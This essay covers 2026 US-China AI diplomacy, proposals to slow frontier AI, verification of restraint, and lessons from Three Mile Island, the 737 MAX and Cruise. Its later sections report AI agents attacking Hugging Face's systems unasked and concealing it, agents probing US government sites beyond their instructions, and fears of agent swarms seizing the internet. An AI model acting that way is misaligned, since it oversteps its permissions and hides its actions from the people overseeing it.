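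Both governments published short accounts of the result. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in its seventh item, which establishes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American wording alongside the Chinese. The two are almost identical, but the American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese account adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

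The close match between the texts matters because each side has publicly committed itself to the same two things. But the texts leave out most of what would make the channel useful. Berkowitz said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each government would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. Beijing spoke warmly of the dialogue, within days calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

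### The November talks in Shenzhen

On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had said the US-China AI dialogue had begun. Eight days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, with Iran, tariffs and farm exports also on the agenda. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

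The evidence for what the leaders agreed on AI is thinner than in September:

| | China's written account | American officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety in general | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed, without details |
| AI in military decisions | No mention | Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved |

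The Chinese column comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which has one sentence on AI, attributed only to Xi. Trump's remark appears in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke had hoped for more and called the military pledge the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

The evidence for that pledge is a television interview that Bessent gave after returning home. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes and that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would leave smaller strikes to machines. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither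 government has explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that both countries had also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a conference in Spain.

### Whose advantage a slowdown would serve

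Between the summer's accidents and the September summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow down. Chinese officials and state media treated the proposal as a competitive move. Asked on September 14 about Amodei's warnings of a Chinese lead, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, developed the charge in detail. It quoted Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, as saying that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers for everyone else. Amodei published his essay the day after Reuters disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and the company had just committed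 to buying huge amounts of computing power. OpenAI endorsed a slowdown within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that big companies can afford audits and safety tests that would cripple smaller ones.

There is good evidence that the companies kept racing, but it does not show that their concern was insincere, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down but feared stopping alone would do the same. The Chinese case is stronger on the terms of a slowdown. Amodei wanted to keep the controls on chip exports to China, and Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that he would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Beijing could fully accept the warnings about the danger and still refuse an arrangement that keeps China second. Rabi's case for a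 test ban rested on the same calculation, made from the side that was ahead.

Chinese commentators also treated the accidents as evidence of American carelessness. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026) listed breaches by Google's and OpenAI's models and compared the United States to a reckless racing driver who keeps hitting the walls. The article accepted that AI may need a "pit stop", but argued that the leader should slow down first and that a global pit stop was neither fair nor realistic while other countries were only starting to catch up.

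Politicians in Washington feared that the leader would do exactly that. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but called losing the American edge a national security threat. In the online magazine UnHerd, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) defended Trump's view. It argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free models on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Inspections before release and a duty to withdraw faulty models do not suit open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. China already leads in these, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. If American rules discouraged American open models, developing countries would come to depend on Chinese ones.

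Trump dismissed the warnings as a conspiracy to help China, while Beijing dismissed them as a tactic to help the United States. American critics have in mind a slowdown that binds only Americans, while Chinese critics have in mind one that freezes every country at its current position. Each objection is reasonable for the slowdown it describes. An agreement that met both objections would have to bind both countries and offer China something for staying behind, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager studied, in which the leader shares other discoveries with the laggard. On chips, Washington was instead becoming more restrictive. It had relaxed controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, in the months before the May summit, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. But on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting,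 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

### What the talks changed for developers

Suppose Halden's agent had frozen transfers at six Chinese banks. Officials in Beijing might suspect an American attack. With a working incident channel, Washington could tell them within hours that it was an accident, which could prevent a retaliatory strike. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted such a line to Beijing on rogue AI. But even with the channel, Halden's rival would still plan to release its model in six weeks, and each government would still expect to lose as much as before if it slowed down alone.

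Bessent himself said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Some advocates of cooperation also recommend keeping the two separate. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States has an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents with China even if it never trusts China or slows its own development. Separating the two makes an agreement easier to reach, because neither government has to give up any capability.

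The diplomacy has therefore reduced the risk of misunderstanding, or will once the channel works, but it has not yet reduced competitive pressure. It could do so indirectly, because a government that can rule out an attack is less likely to answer an accident with a crash programme, and officials who meet regularly may later be able to discuss pacing. More immediately, the new chip controls give China another reason to hurry with chips of its own.

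Changes inside China may do more than the summits to weaken the American argument that Beijing will never slow down. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found developers included a safety report with only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests for extreme risks. DeepSeek hired an outside assessor to examine whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government framework published in September now lists loss of control among the risks of AI, and officials plan a law covering every stage of AI development and use.

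Most of these measures cost the companies little, but Moonshot may lose customers because its measure weakens its model. Alibaba has kept its most powerful new model closed, perhaps out of caution or perhaps just to charge for it. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to restrain autonomous machines, because they could threaten its control. If that is right, both governments fear something similar, even though Chinese officials publicly dismiss warnings of extinction as American scaremongering. American developers would then have less to fear from waiting, as long as they could see that Chinese developers were waiting too.

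### What each side could check

The test ban shows how much agreement depends on what a government can observe from outside. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that aircraft can collect far away, as an American plane did after the first Soviet test in 1949. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, and data from American tests soon showed that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling the two apart. By early 1963 the United States was asking for its inspectors to visit suspicious sites seven times a year, but Khrushchev, who saw inspectors as spies, would accept no more than three visits. The negotiators banned only the tests they could detect from a distance, so underground tests remained legal.

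An AI Frontiers article that restates the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that AI could be easier to monitor. Spies could watch electricity use, construction and the movements of leading researchers. Outside auditors could check how much computing a developer used and for what, and mechanisms built into chips could report or limit their use. The article argues that this monitoring need not be perfect, because the worse each side thinks a race would be, the more doubt about the other's compliance it can tolerate.

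This reasoning explains why a shared scare helps with verification, but it holds only if both governments are about equally afraid. A government that still expects to win the race safely has more to gain from cheating, and its rival will want closer inspection. The article also assumes that a superintelligence project would need large dedicated sites that look different from ordinary AI work. But frontier developers can train their most advanced models in the same kind of data centre that serves their customers, so a satellite photograph of a new building shows how much computing power a company may have but little about what it is doing there.

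A limit on the number of large data centres would be the easiest to check. The United States and the Soviet Union tried a similar approach in 1972, in their first agreement to limit strategic arms. They froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then fitted more warheads to their missiles. An AI developer under a limit on data centres could look for better training methods, and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much a company can gain from those. Limiting the pace of AI development itself would require knowledge of unreleased models, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, hidden AI models can be enough to break an agreement.

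Another problem with controls built into American chips is that they will cover a shrinking part of Chinese development if Chinese companies succeed in building their own chips. Bessent said these companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they may buy, because they are trying to do so. An agreement would need similar mechanisms in Chinese chips, and each country would need to let the other test the mechanisms in its chips.

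Even the incident channel has a verification problem, though a small one. Zhang and Du point out that whoever reports a failure bears the burden and may show attackers where to strike, while everyone else benefits. A government that hears nothing for six months can't tell whether its rival had no accidents or hid them. But when one side reports an accident the other has already discovered, the report is some evidence of honesty and poses little risk to either. AI Frontiers recommended that a dialogue between the two countries develop specific ways to verify restraint. The September texts describe the dialogue only as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

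## How accidents changed competition in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars

An accident at one company can hurt its competitors or help them. After Halden's agent froze payments at six banks, other banks might give up on AI agents altogether, and regulators might write rules that cost every developer money. Either would hurt Halden's main rival, even though it did not cause the accident. Economists call this the contagion effect. The banks might instead switch to the rival, which economists call the competitive effect. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) treats the change in a rival's share price as the net result of the two effects.

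Shared blame gives companies a reason to police one another and accept common rules, but a company gains little from being careful alone, because other companies' mistakes still hurt it. When customers instead switch to competitors, a careful company can benefit, but it can also be tempted to expand hastily while its competitor is weakened.

Studies of airline crashes have found that a crash can raise or lower rival airlines' share prices. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that the crashed airline's closest competitors did better on the stock market than other rivals, which suggests that investors expected passengers to switch to them. It also found an industry-wide loss. Whether rivals gain or lose seems to depend on the number of deaths. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' shares fell after large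 disasters and rose after crashes with few deaths.

The number of competitors also matters. *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) found that a bankruptcy lowered the value of the bankrupt firm's competitors by 1% on average. But in industries with only a few large firms, the survivors can gain market share, as *Industry contagion in loan spreads* notes. Frontier AI is such an industry, so these studies suggest that a modest accident would help the other developers and a severe one would hurt them all. Share prices only reflect what investors expect, so one has to follow an industry for years after an accident to see whether companies became more careful.

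### Three Mile Island and the utilities that inspected each other

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio reactor made by the same manufacturer. The operators there had noticed in time, but nobody had passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

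After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, nearly went bankrupt, and other utilities clearly lost more from shared blame than they gained from a rival's trouble. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) lists among the consequences cancelled plants, tighter safety rules and delays in certifying reactors already built. According to Ferstl (2012), the study found that utility shares fell, especially those of companies that had nuclear plants or planned them.

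The utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in Atlanta that December. Executives of two utilities, Duke Power and Salt River Project, jointly led the group that guided its creation, according to an account published by the National Academies. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former utility executive (Wallace, 2011), lists its four main programmes: evaluating plants, training staff, analysing events and helping plants that needed it. The early plan was to send teams of four to six people to each plant.

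The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations rates each plant and keeps the ratings from the public, but the chief executives of all the utilities see how their plants compare. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes safety practice before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and calls the success of this self-regulation surprising.

The utilities let each other's staff inspect their reactors partly because they hardly competed. Each had a monopoly in its own territory, and state regulators set its prices to cover approved costs. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but it did not lose customers to neighbouring utilities. Utilities also gave away little of commercial value by explaining how they ran their plants.

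Another possible reason was pooled liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended in 1975, each reactor has its own insurance, and if that runs out, the owners of all large reactors share the rest of the bill. The blogger Devanney argues that the utilities founded INPO because they belatedly realised, after Three Mile Island, that they were insuring one another. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total available at more than $16 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the owners could owe up to about $158 million per reactor beyond the first $500 million, payable at no more than $24.7 million a year.

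In 1979, however, the most an owner could owe the pool for one accident was $5 million per reactor. The claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, which the plant's own insurance covered, so the other utilities paid nothing. Pooled liability that small can't explain much of why the utilities created INPO. They had far more to lose if a second accident led the government to close their reactors or turned the public against nuclear power for good. Insurance probably did more to keep INPO going than to start it. Devanney notes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, and the utilities' own mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

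INPO also relied on a government agency that could shut plants down, and its private criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had much more effect once the agency had done so. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

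American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, and by 1990 it had fewer than two. The average plant produced 56% of its maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Fewer sudden shutdowns mean less strain on equipment and operators, so they are a reasonable though indirect sign of safety. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to these improvements. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes federal reform proceeding alongside the industry's own, and operators were also gaining experience. Much of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when some states began to open their electricity markets to competition.

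Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident typically cost nearly three times as much per unit of capacity, after inflation, as those finished before it, and took about twice as long to build. Wallace counts 100 plants cancelled after the accident and no new licence for 32 years. But the slump had begun earlier. Growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 until the accident. lc's argument that the accident made American reactors uneconomic therefore overstates the accident's role.

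INPO is good evidence that companies will inspect one another when they expect to share the blame for the next accident. It is weaker evidence about companies that compete closely, because the utilities faced little competitive pressure. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its laboratory would show them its unreleased models.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners, so they compete for almost every order. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, prepared to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing quickly offered new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead, and called it the 737 MAX.

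The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames much of what followed on pressure to compete with the A320neo. Boeing cut costs, protected the schedule and tried to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

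In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The pilots, who did not know the software existed, counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. That December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed three days after the crash.

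The first crash was a warning, and the agency had calculated its implications. But flights stopped only after a second crash, and foreign regulators grounded the plane before the American agency did. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

Boeing's losses ran to more than $20 billion. Airbus gained, but by less than one might expect. The two companies delivered the following numbers of aircraft:

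| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 806 | 380 | 157 |
| Airbus | 800 | 863 | 566 |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft than the year before, while Airbus delivered only 63 more. (The pandemic cut both companies' deliveries in 2020.) Airbus's factories were already busy and it had A320-family orders booked years ahead, so an airline that cancelled a 737 MAX order would join a long queue for Airbus jets. Switching manufacturers also means retraining pilots and mechanics. Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders, but most of Boeing's customers waited.

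In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, gives the agency more control over the company employees who carry out checks on its behalf, and protects whistleblowers. It also gave manufacturers two years to get pending designs approved before they would have to meet a modern standard for cockpit warnings. Boeing missed that deadline for two versions of the MAX, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. Some lawmakers reasonably thought that different warning systems in otherwise similar cockpits would confuse pilots. But Congress also relaxed the deadline to fit Boeing's schedule, less than four years after the second crash.

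On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Cró and colleagues report that a subsequent FAA audit of MAX production recorded 33 failures in 89 tests. The new law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, so this manufacturing failure was largely outside its scope. But two crashes, a 20-month grounding and a change of chief executive had not stopped Boeing from delivering badly assembled aircraft.

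Cró and colleagues examined share prices around eight non-fatal Boeing incidents in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell, while those of Airbus and its smaller competitor Embraer rose, so the benefit to rivals was stronger than any contagion from Boeing's losses. Airlines as a group showed no clear effect, but those with mostly Boeing fleets lost value, though less than Boeing did.

The FAA responded differently in 2024 than it had in 2019. It grounded aircraft with the same panel within a day, and later that month it capped MAX production at 38 a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented and reports that the agency approved an increase to 47 in May 2026. Boeing wants to reach 52 next. It has opened another assembly line in Everett, Washington, but must complete an FAA audit before it can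 deliver aircraft from there or speed up production, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

Before 2024 a Boeing manager could meet a delivery target by hurrying the line, but under the production cap the company needs the FAA's agreement that its factories are in order before it can build more. A production limit may therefore restrain a company for longer than a fine or a new paperwork rule, because the company has to satisfy the regulator before each increase, though the limit isn't permanent. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) reports 4,870 unfilled orders and a long-term target of 63 a month, so Boeing will have a strong reason to press for every increase.

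### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 California allowed two companies, Waymo and Cruise, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), which had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise was expanding quickly and planned to enter many more cities.

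On October 2 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then registered the collision incorrectly, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it started to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that they had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide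 two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

A human driver had hit the woman first, so Cruise might have survived the crash itself. But it was less than candid with the regulator, which then had reason to distrust everything else Cruise reported. GM could have kept funding Cruise, which had put some cars back on the road in other states with human drivers, but a robotaxi business would have needed years more spending while Waymo moved ahead.

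Waymo received only a little of the blame. A crowd in San Francisco burned one of its cars in February 2024. A state commission put the company's expansion plans on hold that month, then approved them in March. Later that year, California passed a law that lets police report any company's driverless cars for traffic violations. By November 2025, when the DMV greatly widened the area where Waymo could operate, the company was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A paper from the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only company with a permit for driverless service beyond testing.

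This case counts against the idea that blaming one company leads to rules that hold back the whole industry. Competition between Cruise and Waymo eased because Cruise's business disappeared, but Waymo grew, and the number of driverless rides rose far above its 2023 level. The Miami Herald reported in May 2026 that Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week and aimed to reach a million by the end of the year, with Tesla and Amazon's Zoox still well behind.

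In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars after some had driven onto flooded roads. Later that month it suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and, a day later, took its cars off freeways in several regions because they handled construction zones badly (SFist, 2026). In August California approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger territory and a new vehicle. On November 11 the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after three had entered a closed construction site on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

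According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV complained that the incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways. The company pointed out that nobody had been hurt. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

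The DMV stopped Cruise's whole driverless service but only part of Waymo's. There are good reasons for the difference, since nobody was injured this time and Waymo was not accused of misleading anyone. A narrow order also makes it easier for a company to admit faults, because it can expect to keep most of its business while it fixes them. But officials may also have hesitated to shut down the only large robotaxi service in the state. Waymo's pause outside California looks like a costly safety measure that nobody required, but it cost less than it would have in 2023 because no other robotaxi company could have taken over the rides.

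### When an accident makes caution pay

In all three industries people knew which company was responsible, but this protected its competitors only where outsiders could also tell careful companies from careless ones. Waymo had its own record of miles and crashes. The other utilities had nothing comparable in 1979, and the public saw all reactors as sharing the same danger. If customers think Halden's accident could have happened to any developer, a careful competitor will be as unprotected as those utilities were unless outside testers can vouch for it.

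In all three industries, a regulator's power to stop operations made a difference. Peach Bottom's owner ignored years of private criticism until the government closed the plant. The MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash because the FAA allowed it, and after 2024 Boeing could not expand production without showing the FAA that its work had improved. California could withdraw a permit within weeks of an accident, without waiting for a new law or a court case. The threat of a shutdown also has to be believable, which is harder when customers depend on the company. A government that ran its hospitals or cyber defence on Halden's models would find it difficult to switch those models off.

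Customers disciplined companies much less than regulators did. Electricity customers had no other supplier, and airlines could leave Boeing only slowly. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* found that even among airlines, where switching looks easy, crashes at large American carriers between 1984 and 1997 did not lead passengers to switch to other large carriers. Many AI customers could move to another developer in days, so Halden might lose more business from an accident than Boeing lost from its crashes. But easy switching also makes caution commercially riskier before an accident, because the same customers can leave a developer whose new model is four months late.

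None of these regulators had much reason to fear that stopping a company would give a hostile country a dangerous lead. In 1979, people didn't see civilian nuclear power as a race with the Soviet Union, and the US Navy went on building reactors for its submarines. Boeing's main rival was European, so grounding the MAX was a commercial problem for the United States rather than a military one. Driverless cars come closest to AI in this respect. In April 2025 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced looser federal rules for them and said that the country was in a race with China to out-innovate. California's DMV, which is responsible for safety on the state's roads and not for keeping the United States ahead of China, restricted Waymo's cars anyway.

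## How competing AI companies respond to an accident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had asked them to. The agents had worked as a group and concealed what they were doing. The breach injured nobody and did little economic damage.

After Cruise's accident, Waymo expanded while Cruise was in trouble. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities expected to share the blame for the next accident and began inspecting one another. OpenAI's competitors could have taken either course, and in public they leaned towards the utilities' view. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in endorsing slower development, but their companies' actions were less consistent.

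### Why a small accident alarmed competitors

Anthropic's Dario Amodei admitted that the breach was easy to dismiss because it had done little harm, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that the agents' behaviour mattered more than the damage. They had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. More capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could have caused a catastrophe. Because capabilities were rising quickly, he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

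On this reading, the breach was a warning about every developer's next models. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He advised every frontier developer to act as if the breach had happened to it.

In Tan's model, a developer that thinks itself safer than a rival has an extra motive to deploy first. Taking this advice would weaken that motive. If Halden's rival responded to the frozen payments by testing its own agents and found the same fault, it would have to lower its estimate of its own safety as well as Halden's. It could then no longer justify hurrying by claiming to be the safer developer.

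AI developers were also better informed than the nuclear industry had been before Three Mile Island, when nobody passed on a clear warning about the stuck valve in Ohio. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach in August. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations drew on it in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article about the mood in the industry, and wrote that OpenAI had effectively lost control of its technology.

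### From the July statement to the September essay

In the month of the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which does not mention the breach. One version has 1,171 signatures and a later copy has 1,386. Senior leaders signed it as well as other staff, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

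More warnings followed in early September. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic reported that users in several countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help build biological weapons.

Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12. He proposed three steps:

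1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
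3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The evaluators matter to the other two steps because a company's rivals have little reason to believe its promises unless someone inside confirms them. Amodei had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind about slowing down because researchers could learn a great deal from current models. If pacing gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, and they used it to work on alignment, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk.

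*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's competitors answered him the same day. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. At lunchtime, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed to be worked out. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

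In the statements Berkowitz quotes, none of the three rivals named a limit, a date or a delay. They had a political reason to sound cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

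Altman announced one concrete decision in an interview released that Saturday, saying OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. AI stocks fell the following week, which suggests investors took the talk of a slowdown seriously and expected it to cost money, although a few days' trading can't show how much.

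### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped work more visibly than its competitors, and did so after its own accidents. It paused parts of its development in July. In the week before Amodei's essay, it delayed launching its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. In late September it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and hours later it paused training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

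On November 19, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers could still use all its existing models.

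In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these measures as first steps towards a law for the whole industry. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, and it would limit how fast AI can improve AI. To do this, he suggested that a developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic would start by trying a 14-day wait.

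### How much time the measures buy

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's scientists can spend the six weeks finding better methods and use them in the run that starts in January.

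Both figures can be right because they measure different things. By pausing alone for six weeks, Anthropic may lose its place in the order of releases, and some customers with it, while hardly delaying the date when somebody builds a dangerous model. The 3-day estimate leaves out the benefit of the security work Anthropic wanted the time for. If that work stops a thief from copying the model, the pause was worth more than a 3-day delay.

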